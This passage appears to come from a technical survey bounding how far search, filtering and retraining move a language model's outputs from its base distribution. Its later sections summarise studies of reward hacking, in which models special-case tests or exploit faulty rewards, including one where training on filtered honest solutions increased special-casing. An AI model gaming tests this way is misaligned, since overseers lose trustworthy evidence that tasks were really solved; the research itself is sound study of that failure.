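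In real formats, the pass probabilities vary with what came before. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object. The model would normally have begun with an ordinary sentence, so the opening JSON tokens had probabilities near zero. Masking forced them anyway, and the model gave 27 instead of 14. Masking can also fail to produce a valid output. Dang and colleagues point out that a model can keep opening brackets, each one valid, until it reaches its length limit without closing any.

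Reddy and colleagues' remedy is to have the model write a free-form draft first, then produce the JSON under masking with the draft in view. This raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. The draft makes valid tokens much more likely, so masking adds little divergence from the model's distribution given the draft. But the divergence from the distribution of the model's direct answers is still at least log(1/p), as with fine-tuning.

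Another remedy is to accept each step with probability proportional to the chance that the output will eventually pass. In the two-block example, this means always accepting b and accepting a with probability 0.01, which gives the same distribution as retrying whole outputs. However, these chances are usually unknown, and small errors in estimating them accumulate.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a test that rejects any output containing c. Suppose the estimated chance of passing is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. Each letter is then a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Every 1,000-letter output still passes, and the KL divergence from P is only 1.1 nats above the minimum of 405.5. Yet the total variation distance from the correctly filtered distribution is about 0.55.

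## Tree searches that keep, drop and revisit branches

Keeping a single branch at each step is risky, because a block that looks good may have no good continuation. Tree searches reduce this risk by keeping several partial outputs. They extend some, drop others, and may return to one they left earlier. Each new block is still a draw from the base model, but it continues a prefix that earlier selection favoured. Counting the paths that the search could have returned is enough to bound the max-divergence.

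### Counting paths

Suppose a program draws two opening blocks and three continuations of each, then returns the best of the six finished outputs. At any position fixed before the program runs, such as the third continuation of the second opening, the opening is an ordinary draw from P and the continuation is an ordinary draw given that opening. The complete output at that position therefore has distribution P, although outputs at different positions may share an opening.

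Many searches don't grow every branch. For these, imagine that the model has drawn all possible branches in advance and the search only uncovers some of them. This doesn't change the distribution of anything the search finds. Number the children of each prefix in the order in which the search uncovers them, so that a list of child numbers labels each complete path. If the returned path always has one of L labels, then for any set A of outputs,

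Q(A) ≤ Σ Pr(the path with this label is in A) = L × P(A),

where the sum runs over the L labels. The max-divergence is therefore at most log L. For a fixed tree scored only at its leaves, which are the finished outputs, L is the number of leaves. The program with six leaves has a bound of log 6 ≈ 1.79 nats.

Dependent draws can have a KL divergence as high as log n, but the leaves of a tree can't. Leaves with a common prefix tend to be in A together or outside it together, which lowers the chance that at least one is in A. Applying Jensen's inequality at each branching point gives

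Pr(at least one leaf is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(A))ᴸ,

which is the exact probability for L independent draws. In the same way, the chance that every leaf is in A is at least P(A)ᴸ. The earlier majorisation argument needs only these two limits, so KL(Q‖P) ≤ log L − (L − 1)/L for any rule that returns one of the leaves. For six leaves this is 0.96 nats.

These tree bounds are derived from elementary probability and are not published theorems. The closest published result is Beirami and colleagues' theorem for blockwise best-of-n, which keeps only one branch.

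### Beam search

Beam search starts with W prefixes. At each later step it draws b continuations of every surviving prefix, scores them all, and keeps the best few. After T expansions it returns one finished output. The first child number in a label ranges from 1 to W, and each of the T later ones ranges from 1 to b, so the density ratio is at most W bᵀ.

If at most W prefixes survive each step, the search draws at most W + WbT blocks, which grows linearly with T. With W = 4, b = 4 and T = 9, the search draws 148 blocks to produce an output of ten blocks. But the density ratio can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million, which gives a max-divergence bound of 13.9 nats.

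This bound doesn't depend on the number of survivors. The limit is 4¹⁰ both for a search that keeps one prefix at each step and draws 40 blocks, and for an exhaustive search that keeps every prefix and draws more than a million. With one survivor, the chain rule gives a KL bound of 6.36 nats. With several survivors, the search can choose between openings after seeing their continuations, so the single-block limit no longer applies at each step, and the path count gives a KL bound of 12.9 nats.

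*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers want such large density ratios. It measures the difficulty of finding a correct answer by the inverse probability of each token, given the correct tokens before it. If each of ten tokens has probability 1/50, the whole answer has probability about 10⁻¹⁷. Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁷ draws to find it, while a step-by-step search needs far fewer. Any search that reliably returns this answer has a max-divergence of about 39 nats.

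He and colleagues study a version of beam search that draws N tokens after each prefix, merges duplicates, and estimates each token's probability from its frequency in the sample. The search ranks prefixes by estimated likelihood and uses a reward model only to choose among finished answers. They construct a model on which this search loses the correct answer at least half the time if N is at most 1/(16p²), where p is the token probability. For p = 1/50, that means up to 156 draws per prefix. Rare tokens that are drawn once get inflated estimates, and the prefixes containing them displace the correct one.

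Discarding tokens with low estimated probability reduces the number of draws needed from roughly the square of the inverse probability to nearly the inverse probability. This guarantee assumes that, at every length, the correct prefix is more likely under the model than any rival prefix by a fixed margin per token.

### Particle methods

Sequential Monte Carlo replaces beam search's strict ranking with random sampling. The program holds W partial outputs, called particles, and extends each by one block drawn from P. It weights each extended particle, usually by the ratio of its new score to its previous one. It then draws W particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, so high-weight particles get several copies and low-weight ones tend to disappear. In the version that *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026)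 describes, the program finally returns one of the W particles, chosen uniformly at random.

If the W places that particles occupy at each step are numbered, a list of T + 1 places describes the ancestry of the output returned after T resamplings. There are Wᵀ⁺¹ such lists, and the output along any fixed list has distribution P. The final pick is any given place with probability 1/W, independently of the text. The density ratio is therefore at most Wᵀ⁺¹/W = Wᵀ.

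Similar weights give a lower bound. If the weights at each step differ by at most a factor r, no particle has more than r/W of the total, so each resampling follows a given ancestry with probability at most r/W. Adding up over all ancestries gives a density ratio of at most rᵀ. A slightly more careful calculation gives

[Wr/(W − 1 + r)]ᵀ,

which is never larger than Wᵀ or rᵀ. At T = 1, this is the bound by Aminian and colleagues for a single weighted lottery. With 16 particles, ten resamplings and r = 4, the three bounds are 27.7 nats from Wᵀ, 13.9 from rᵀ and 12.1 from the combined formula.

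The first two bounds also follow from an exact formula published by Naesseth, Linderman and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Sequential Monte Carlo*. When all blocks come from P, the formula makes an output's density ratio an average of

∏ (own weight at step t) / (mean weight of all particles at step t),

taken over the other particles in a run that contains that output. Each factor is at most W, because the mean includes the output's own weight, and at most r. Naesseth and colleagues choose the final output by weight instead of uniformly, which counts as one more selection.

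Zhu and Lu assume that a prefix's score changes by at most a fixed factor at each step. If the score can at most double or halve, the weights lie between 1/2 and 2, so r = 4. The bound of 4ᵀ holds for any number of particles, whereas Wᵀ grows as developers add particles to improve accuracy.

The count assumes that the blocks come from P, but *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) extends particles under a grammar constraint, which prevents many invalid outputs. Its method outperforms those that apply the constraints only to finished outputs, with a fifth to a tenth as many particles. For such a search, Wᵀ limits the density ratio relative to the constrained distribution. Multiplying Wᵀ by 1/(α₁α₂⋯), the density ratio that the constraint itself can introduce, gives a limit relative to P. Here αₜ is the probability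 of a valid token at step t.

### Choosing where to expand

More flexible searches have no fixed schedule. Best-first search extends whichever prefix looks most promising, and Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort between promising branches and little-explored ones. Suppose a search can add a child to any existing prefix at any time, draws at most N blocks in total, and returns an output of T blocks.

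Let the child numbers along the returned path be i₁, i₂, …, i_T. To reach child number i₁, the search must have drawn i₁ opening blocks. It must then have drawn i₂ children of that opening, and so on. These are all different draws, so

i₁ + i₂ + … + i_T ≤ N.

The running totals i₁, i₁ + i₂, and so on are T different numbers between 1 and N, and any such set of T numbers corresponds to exactly one label. The number of labels is therefore the binomial coefficient C(N, T), and

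Q(y) ≤ C(N, T) × P(y).

For T = 1, the coefficient is N, which is the bound for best-of-N. For any T, it is one of the terms that sum to 2ᴺ, so the max-divergence of any such search is below N log 2, or one bit per block draw. The table compares three ways to use 40 block draws to produce an output of ten blocks.

| Search | Possible paths | Max-divergence bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four whole outputs | 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
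| Best of four candidates for each block | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million | 13.9 | 6.36 |
| Free choice of where to expand | C(40, 10) ≈ 848 million | 20.6 | 19.6 |

The limit of one bit per draw would allow 27.7 nats here.

A simple program comes close to the bound of 20.6 nats. It redraws each block until the block passes a test, but moves on earlier if it needs the remaining draws to finish the output. All ten blocks pass exactly when at least ten of 40 independent draws would pass. If a draw passes with probability 0.01, the program makes outputs with ten passing blocks about 645 million times more likely than under the base distribution, which is 20.3 nats. As the pass probability approaches zero, the ratio approaches C(40, 10), whose natural logarithm is 20.6, so no smaller bound on the max-divergence can hold for every search of this size.

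The KL divergence of this program is only about 0.74 nats, because it almost never finds ten passing blocks. With a pass probability of 1/4, it finds ten in 56% of runs and its KL divergence is 10.7 nats, compared with a limit of 6.36 nats for drawing four candidates per block. Its divergence is higher because it moves on as soon as a block passes and uses the saved draws on harder steps.

N has to be a hard limit, since the bound from the average number of draws doesn't apply to blocks. N counts every block that could become part of the returned output, including those on abandoned branches. It doesn't count blocks that the search draws only to judge a prefix and can never return, because they add no new paths and affect the choice between paths in the same way as random noise in a score.

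### When the count is too high

Labels often share text, but the path count includes each one as a separate chance to find an output. A search that draws two openings and eight continuations of each has 16 leaves, yet it can make any opening at most twice as likely. If the final score depends only on the opening, the max-divergence is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the path count gives a bound of log 16 ≈ 2.77 nats. Beam search often behaves this way when all survivors descend from the same early prefix.

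Merging identical prefixes also reduces the number of real choices. In the search that He and colleagues study, a merged prefix gets one set of N draws instead of one set per copy. The search can return an output only if each of its tokens appears among those draws. If token t has probability pₜ after the tokens before it, the density ratio is therefore at most

∏ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᴺ]/pₜ.

For example, if N = 16 and an output has ten tokens, eight with probability 0.9 each and two with probability 0.01 each, the ratio is at most 513 (6.24 nats). Counting labels gives a looser bound of 16¹⁰ (27.7 nats).

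Weak scores lower the bound for particle methods, as they do for soft best-of-n. If the weights never differ by more than 10%, ten resamplings give a bound of 10 log 1.1 ≈ 0.95 nats. Beam search uses only the ranking of the scores, as best-of-n does, so weak scores don't change its bound.

### Aiming for a known distribution

Another approach is to design the search to approximate a target distribution whose divergence from P is known. Suppose scores r(y) are between 0 and 1, and the target is the tilted distribution, proportional to P(y)exp(βr(y)). Its max-divergence from P is at most β, and its KL divergence is at most β²/8. With β = 2, these limits are 2 nats and 0.5 nats for outputs of any length, whereas bounds that count paths would grow with every step.

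VGB, the backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, approximates a target of this form by a random walk on the tree of prefixes. At each step the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it adds a block or deletes the last one. The probability of adding a particular block is proportional to the model's probability for that block times the score of the extended prefix, and the probability of deleting the last block is proportional to the current prefix's score. Unlike action-level sampling, which only adds blocks, VGB can undo a choice when later scores reveal a mistake.

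We can find the distribution the walk approaches by giving the link between each prefix and its parent a weight equal to the prefix's probability under P times its score. The rules above make the walk follow links in proportion to these weights. Over a long run, the time it spends at any point is therefore proportional to the total weight of the links there. A finished output y has only one link, so the walk spends time there in proportion to P(y) times its final score. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes affect how fast the walk converges, but not the relative probabilities of finished outputs.

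If intermediate scores are within a constant factor of the true expected final scores, and the final scores are exact, the walk needs on the order of H² steps for an output of H blocks. It then stops on a finished output with probability at least on the order of 1/H, so the program may have to run it many times, bringing the total to around H³ steps. A modified walk could reduce the total to around H².

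The output distribution is guaranteed to be within total variation distance δ of the target, which is weaker than a bound on either divergence from P. This guarantee implies that an event A with probability P(A) has probability at most e^β P(A) + δ after selection. For a very rare event, δ can be the larger term. But the number of steps grows only with log(1/δ), so reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a billion takes about 4.5 times as many steps.

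The available guarantees for particle methods improve more slowly. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the total variation error of sequential Monte Carlo with W particles is at most

H √(C(1 + D)/W).

C is the largest density ratio between the target and P for a single step, and D is the largest chi-squared divergence between the true intermediate targets and those implied by the scores. With ten steps, C = 2 and perfect scores (so D = 0), an error of 0.1 requires 20,000 particles and an error of 0.01 requires two million. If the scores are within a constant factor of their true values, adding an outer rejection step makes the error fall exponentially.

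Golowich and colleagues also show that sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of √H particles even when the scores are perfect and a simple one-particle method would be exact. Their modified algorithm avoids this by accepting or rejecting each extension individually. But if the scores are only roughly accurate, no particle method that looks just one step ahead can work for every output length with a fixed number of particles.

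Zhu and Lu identify another condition, that a prefix's score should be close to the average score of its one-block extensions, since both predict the same final reward. If the relative mismatch at each of T steps is at most of order 1/T, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows polynomially with T. They also prove that if the mismatch is not small, the computation needed for accurate sampling can grow exponentially.

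In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the compute that step-by-step rejection needs. Standard rejection accepts a proposal with probability exp(v − B), where v is its estimated value and B is the highest value any proposal could have. When typical values are far below B, the program rejects almost every proposal. Madhow and colleagues train a second function to predict a suitable B for the current state, so that only a small fraction of proposals have values above it, and the program always accepts those.

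A lower baseline saves draws but treats all proposals above it alike, which distorts the target. It can't increase the largest density ratio at that step, because the highest-valued proposals are no longer favoured over others above the baseline. Madhow and colleagues bound the resulting total variation error. On a two-dimensional test problem, their method achieved alignment similar to best-of-n's with a seventh of the model queries. On LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion instead of word by word, it needed 20–40% fewer queries for a fixed prompt.

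Implementations don't always satisfy the conditions of these proofs. In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it reaches a finished output, which they acknowledge can bias the result. The theorem's guarantee about distance from the target then no longer applies. If the program draws its candidate blocks from P and limits their number, the path count still gives a valid bound, though usually a very large one.

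### Scorers under search pressure

A search can find outputs extremely unlikely under P, so it can also find prefixes that a scorer greatly overrates. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this problem for process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. The paper calls a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer.

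Suppose independent normal noise affects each score, and a search keeps only the highest-scoring prefix. The candidates include k viable prefixes and m non-viable ones, and the scorer's average advantage for viable prefixes is at most γ standard deviations of the noise. The search keeps a non-viable prefix whenever all viable ones score below some cutoff and at least one non-viable one scores above it. For any number a, this has probability at least

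Φ(a)ᵏ [1 − Φ(a + γ)ᵐ],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

With one viable prefix among 16 and γ = 1, the best choice of a shows that the search fails at that step at least 48% of the time. If the pool grows to 64 without adding viable prefixes, this lower bound rises to 71%. If the number of viable prefixes also rises, to four, the bound falls to 37%. A wider search therefore helps only when the base model proposes enough good steps.

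These failures accumulate because a non-viable prefix can never lead to the right answer. If each of 20 steps has at least a 5% chance of failure, the search fails at least 64% of the time. Keeping several prefixes helps, because the search then fails only if enough overrated prefixes appear together to push out every viable one. But semantically similar prefixes often share the same scoring error, so this is more likely than it would be if the errors were independent.

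Joo and Klabjan compared step-level beam search with best-of-n on four mathematics benchmarks, using two small language models and budgets of 16 and 64 candidates. Beam search drew four continuations of each partial solution it kept. It was less accurate than best-of-n in nine of the 16 comparisons, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 72.4% of the MATH-500 problems with beam search and 75.2% with best-of-16. The extra selection at each step gave no consistent benefit, though some differences are small and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

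For a ten-step solution, a beam search that starts with 64 prefixes and draws four continuations of each survivor has a max-divergence bound of 16.6 nats, compared with 4.16 nats for best-of-64. Beam search can therefore move much further from the base distribution without solving more problems.

Beam search can fail even when the scorer gives the exact average reward of every prefix, as an example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows. The model writes 20 random bits. Outputs that begin with 1 get a reward of 1/512, while outputs that begin with 0 get 1 if their last ten bits are all zero and 0 otherwise. After ten bits, prefixes that begin with 0 have an average reward of 1/1024, half that of the others. A search that keeps up to 512 prefixes therefore drops every prefix that begins with 0, and its final reward is 1/512. Sampling outputs in proportion to probability times reward gives an average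 reward of at least 1/3.

Particle methods may suffer less because they don't always follow the highest score. In tests by Golowich and colleagues, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles outperformed best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems, but closeness to the target did not explain the gain. On synthetic tasks, less accurate intermediate scores led to larger sampling errors, as their theory predicts. On the mathematics problems, however, accuracy was often higher when the estimated divergence between the true and approximate intermediate targets was larger.

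Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, is a beam search that penalises similarity between the prefixes it keeps, so that one shared scoring error is less likely to affect the whole set. It gave the best or equal-best accuracy in 14 of the 16 settings, and raised the Phi-3.5-mini model's MATH-500 accuracy with 64 candidates from 66.4% to 70.2%. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to the scores reduced accuracy by 12.7% for ordinary step-level beam search and by 1.4% for maximin search. Both searches draw the same number of continuations at each step, so counting paths gives the same bound for both.

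## Repeated rounds of filtering and retraining

Developers often apply one selection step to the results of another. They put the same drafts through several filters, or train a model on selected outputs and then select again from the new model. For some sequences of steps, adding the divergences of the individual steps gives the total divergence from the base distribution, but for others the sum is far below the total.

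### Several filters on one model

*MusaCoder* (2026) describes the training of a model that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The pipeline discards candidates that don't parse, don't compile, give wrong numbers, run unstably or seem to cheat the tests. Only candidates that pass every test survive, so the whole sequence acts as a single test. If a program draws until one candidate survives, both divergences from the base distribution P are log(1/p), where p is the chance that a single draw passes everything. By the rules of conditional probability,

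log(1/p) = log(1/p₁) + log(1/p₂) + … + log(1/pₖ),

where p₂ is the pass rate of the second filter among outputs that passed the first, p₃ is the pass rate of the third among outputs that passed both, and so on. Changing the order of the filters changes the individual terms but not the total.

Pass rates measured separately on the base model can give a badly wrong answer. The table shows two filters that each pass 10% of ordinary draws.

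| How the filters overlap | Second filter's pass rate among survivors | Average draws | KL and max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pass the same outputs | 100% | 10 | 2.30 |
| They are independent | 10% | 100 | 4.61 |
| They conflict | 1% | 1,000 | 6.91 |

Adding the filters' separate divergences gives 4.61 nats in every row. A filter for short answers and a filter for thorough ones could easily conflict, and if no output passes both, the program never returns anything. Lenient filters are safer. If two filters each pass 90% of draws, at least 80% of draws pass both, so together the filters move outputs at most 0.223 nats from the base distribution, barely more than the 0.211 nats from adding their separate divergences.

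Some pipelines automatically produce the right pass rates, with each filter's rate measured among outputs that passed the earlier filters. A kernel that doesn't compile has no numerical results to check, so the accuracy test runs only on kernels that compile. Other filters compare outputs with each other. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, favours questions on which several sampled answers agree. Whether an answer is kept then depends on the other samples, and the mix of questions changes too. If a pipeline kept a question only when all its samples agreed, the answers to that question would diverge from the base distribution by at most log(1/a), where a is the chance of agreement.

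A filter's KL divergence also adds to that of any later selection among the outputs that pass. If a program takes the best of four outputs that have passed a 10% filter, the total KL divergence is at most 2.30 + 0.64 = 2.94 nats. The two can be added because the filter gives every surviving output the same density ratio, so it doesn't matter which of them the later step selects. The addition fails when best-of-n is the earlier step, because it gives different outputs different ratios.

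### Repeating best-of-n

Choosing the better of two outputs, each already the better of two draws, gives the best of four draws. More generally, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BOND* that M rounds of best-of-n on the same score are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᴹ.

One round of best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.193 nats when ties are negligible, so adding two rounds gives 0.386. But best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.636 nats. To see where the rest comes from, let Q₁ and Q₂ be the distributions after one and two rounds. Then

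KL(Q₂‖P) = KL(Q₂‖Q₁) + E[log Q₁(y)/P(y)],

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from Q₂. The first term is 0.193 nats. The second term contains the same log ratio as the cost of the first round, but that cost was an average over Q₁. The second round favours the outputs that the first round had already made more likely, and this raises the average from 0.193 to 0.443.

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the total divergence after two rounds of selection can exceed the sum of the divergences for each round. In an earlier example, selection raised an output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, a divergence of only 0.006 nats. If a second round raises it from one in a thousand to one half, the divergence for that round is 2.76 nats. The total divergence from P is then 6.21 nats, more than twice the sum for the two rounds.

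Max-divergences can always be added across rounds, because the density ratio after two rounds is the product of the ratios for each round. Replacing the expectation above with its largest possible value gives a mixed rule, which adds the KL divergence of the last round to the max-divergences of all earlier rounds. The table shows the results of applying these rules to repeated best-of-4.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | KL divergence | Sum of KL divergences | Max-divergence |
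|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.27 | 2.77 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| 10 | best-of-1,048,576 | 12.86 | 6.36 | 13.86 |

For ten rounds, the KL divergences sum to 6.36 nats, less than half the true value, while the mixed rule gives a valid bound of 13.11 nats, which is only slightly too high. The sum is a valid bound for ten successive blocks, because each selection acts on new text. It fails for ten rounds on whole outputs because each round pushes the same text in the same direction.

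Without retraining, a ten-round procedure chooses one of 4¹⁰ independent draws from P, so its KL divergence from P is at most 12.86 nats, even if every round uses a different reward model. The divergence can be much lower when the reward models rank outputs differently. For example, if the first round keeps the better of two outputs and the second keeps the worse of two, the total is 0.136 nats, which is less than after the first round alone.

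### Training on the selected outputs

Without retraining, ten rounds of best-of-4 would take about a million draws for each answer. Retraining avoids this by teaching a new model to produce the selected outputs directly, so each round takes only four draws per training prompt. If each new model reproduced the selected distribution exactly, eight rounds would move the outputs 10 nats from the base distribution. Moving them that far in a single round would take about 60,000 draws.

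Sessa and colleagues call their version best-of-n distillation, or BOND. It trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution of an anchor model, then moves the anchor towards the newly trained model and repeats. The practical version uses n = 2 and updates the anchor at every step, as a moving average of the model's weights. When they applied it to Gemma 7B, the KL divergence from the original model rose in a straight line. Repeating best-of-2 exactly would also produce a nearly straight line, since each round after the first few adds about 0.69 nats.

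A more common method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, discards failed attempts and trains on the rest. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call it a standard way to train language-model agents. They find that it raises the share of software problems an agent solves by 2.4%, while a variant that keeps failed attempts but doesn't train on their faulty steps raises it by 3.7%. Counting draws can't bound the variant's divergence, even with perfect training, because its training target isn't the distribution of any set of complete selected outputs.

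Selection can also happen without a developer planning it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of Midjourney, which generates four pictures for each prompt. Users choose one to enlarge, the enlarged pictures enter public datasets, and later models train on them. Ferbach and colleagues model the user's choice as the weighted lottery of soft best-of-n, with β = 1 and K pictures to choose from.

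Each round multiplies an output's density by less than K, so the max-divergence after t rounds is below t log K. If rewards differ by at most 1, Aminian and colleagues' bound for the lottery is tighter. With four pictures (K = 4), their bound is 0.64 nats per round instead of 1.39.

The max-divergence can also never exceed log(1/p*), where p* is the initial probability of the outputs with the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if p* is above zero, the loop converges to the initial distribution restricted to those outputs. Mild preferences, repeated endlessly, therefore have the same final effect as a filter that keeps only the highest-reward outputs. In one of their experiments, the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane. After ten rounds of retraining on small images from ten classes, the model's output had collapsed towards aeroplanes. In another,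 the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward was not intended to favour any class, but the class proportions still became more unequal.

### Mixing the original data back in

Ferbach and colleagues show that a loop can have a fixed bound for any number of rounds if every round also trains on reference data, meaning real data or samples from the original model. Let s be the share of curated outputs in each round's training data. Starting from the reference distribution, if s is below 1/K, then after any number of rounds

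KL ≤ log[(1 − s)/(1 − sK)].

If no output is more than m times as likely as in the reference distribution, the next round can raise that ratio to at most (1 − s) + sKm. The ratio starts at 1, so it can never exceed (1 − s)/(1 − sK), the value at which this expression equals m. The max-divergence is therefore at most the log of that value. With four candidates (K = 4) and 20% curated data (s = 0.2), the bound is log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats.

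The condition on s matters because a larger share allows growth to compound. Suppose half of the training data comes from best-of-4 selection, and a very rare output always wins. Its probability roughly doubles each round until it makes up about 46% of all outputs.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies a different kind of mixing, in which each new model is a normalised product of powers of the best-of-n distribution, the current model and the original model. The paper proves that this loop converges to an equilibrium of a game between two models, where each is rewarded for outputs that beat the other's and penalised by β for each nat of KL divergence from the original model.

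When scores are continuous, every model in this loop has the form of a best-of-a distribution for some number a. For β above 1, substituting this form into the update shows that a settles at β/(β − 1), whatever the value of n. With β = 1.25, the result is best-of-5, which has a KL divergence of 0.81 nats from the original model. If β is 1 or less, a grows without limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a model with finitely many outputs still converges, but its limit may be very far from where it started. Mixing in the original model therefore guarantees a small divergence only if the original model has enough weight.

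The bound for mixed data uses only the number of candidates, so it holds even if preferences change between rounds. This matters because Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, argue that exposure to a model's outputs changes what people like. In their analysis, a loop without reference data can converge on whichever output has a sufficient early advantage, while enough reference data leads to a single equilibrium from any starting point. Their proof of uniqueness requires far more reference data than the divergence bound does. For a choice rule of ordinary sharpness (τ = 1 in their notation), their sensitivity constant is about 139, which would require the curated share to be below about 0.7%.

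A bound on how far outputs move from the base distribution doesn't control the direction in which they move. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments in which attackers manipulated the preferences used for curation. Adding a limited amount of real data did not stop the attack from steering the model.

### When the new model doesn't match

These calculations assume that each new model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Ferbach and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their theorems on curation, where the model can represent any distribution and fits the selected one perfectly. In real training, the model sees a limited number of examples and has to generalise from them.

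If a prompt's best answer has probability one in a million, a model trained to match best-of-4 exactly would produce it with probability nearly four in a million. But four samples will almost never include that answer, and neither will the 40 drawn over ten rounds if the model generalises poorly, so the training data will almost never contain direct evidence that the answer should become more likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proves a general lower bound for methods that train a model towards its own best outputs by sampling and scoring. In the worst case, the number of samples these methods need grows polynomially with a coefficient that measures how poorly the original model covers those outputs.

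Generalisation can also change a model without any selection. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two versions of GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 self-generated examples. The version trained on filtered examples averaged 0.421 over several benchmarks, while the version trained on unfiltered examples averaged 0.205, far below the original model. If the examples were ordinary draws from the model, training on them without a filter would be best-of-1, which has zero divergence, so a perfect fit would have left the model unchanged.

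*MusaCoder* reports that rejection-sampling fine-tuning severely narrowed the range of kernels its model wrote, and that the model began to imitate a few common templates. Filtering alone causes some narrowing, but it preserves the relative frequencies of the programs that pass. The paper's remedy was to choose training examples in a way that preserved more variety.

Fitting errors are most serious when they bring back the behaviour that the filter removed. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a prompt that encouraged special-casing, a way of passing tests without solving the problem. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions, and removed the encouraging prompt before training. The final dataset had 146 examples, many of which they also checked by hand.

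Training on this dataset made GPT-4o-mini special-case more often, even on problems from the same distribution, although a model that reproduced the dataset's distribution would never special-case. The reasoning that accompanied the honest answers often discussed the tests, and the researchers conclude that training reinforced this reasoning along with the answers. The same data also raised the rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates.

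Filtering can work well in other settings. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit faulty rewards, removed every example of cheating before fine-tuning, and cheating then stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, but they show that a filter's pass rate can't predict what a model will learn from the outputs that pass.

Retraining also changes a model's outputs on prompts where the filter was never applied. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a "teacher" model, prompted to be obsessed with cats, wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. A filter that looks for mentions of cats could not have caught this, because the training data contained only numbers. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method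 that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, so other training methods may behave differently.

A similar spread occurs in reinforcement learning, which also trains on scored samples. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 training runs on coding problems with exploitable loopholes. Models that cheated more often at the start did not always reach widespread cheating sooner. The paper's simulator, built to predict when cheating would become widespread, lets the outcomes on one prompt change the model's behaviour on others. Selection without retraining has no such effect, because choosing among answers to one prompt does not change the answers to any other.

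For these reasons, a bound from counting draws holds for the outputs selected in the first round, but not for the model trained on them. Developers can then treat the new model, R, as a new base distribution and bound the next round's divergence from R. To relate that round's selected distribution, Q, to the original P, they can use the earlier identity:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖R) + E[log R(y)/P(y)].

The first term has a structural bound. The second is an average over returned outputs, and software can calculate the ratio for each one if it can read both models' token probabilities. Retraining has one advantage over selection here, because R is an ordinary model with readable probabilities. But like other estimates from samples, this average can miss a rare output with a very large ratio.

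Sessa and colleagues compared their moving-average anchor with one updated every 50 steps. Rewards rose at the same rate in both runs, but the KL divergence rose much more slowly with the moving average. Both runs used best-of-2, so counting draws could not have revealed this difference, and the KL divergence had to be measured.

### Rewriting candidates between rounds

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, chooses some as parents, and changes them to produce the next generation. A language model may make this change by following an instruction to rewrite a draft. A rewritten draft is not a draw from P, so the earlier bounds don't apply to it.

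A bound does exist relative to the same loop with parents chosen at random. Suppose each generation has 20 drafts, and each new draft has one parent, chosen at random from the better half of the previous generation. Any given draft is then chosen as that parent with probability at most 2/20, twice its chance under random choice. The earlier argument for particle methods applies to each line of descent, so ten generations can make a randomly chosen final draft at most 2¹⁰ times as likely, a max-divergence of at most 6.93 nats. Returning the best of the final 20 drafts raises the bound by log 20, to 9.93 nats.

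The bound compares the final output with a single draft that the model has rewritten ten times without any selection. That draft can already be far from P. If every rewrite adds a paragraph, for example, it ends up much longer than the model's ordinary answers. A developer who wants assurance about the final output therefore has to test the loop with parents chosen at random, as well as the original model. The bound also assumes that rewriting doesn't depend on the scores. If the rewriting model sees a judge's comments, those comments can change the text in ways the bound doesn't cover, because it accounts only for the choice of parents.

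Combining two parents weakens the bound considerably. A draft with two parents has up to four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and selection may have acted on each of them. In the worst case, all 40 parent choices in each generation count toward the bound. Over ten generations, that makes 400 choices at 0.693 nats each, for a bound of 277 nats.

### Limits from population genetics

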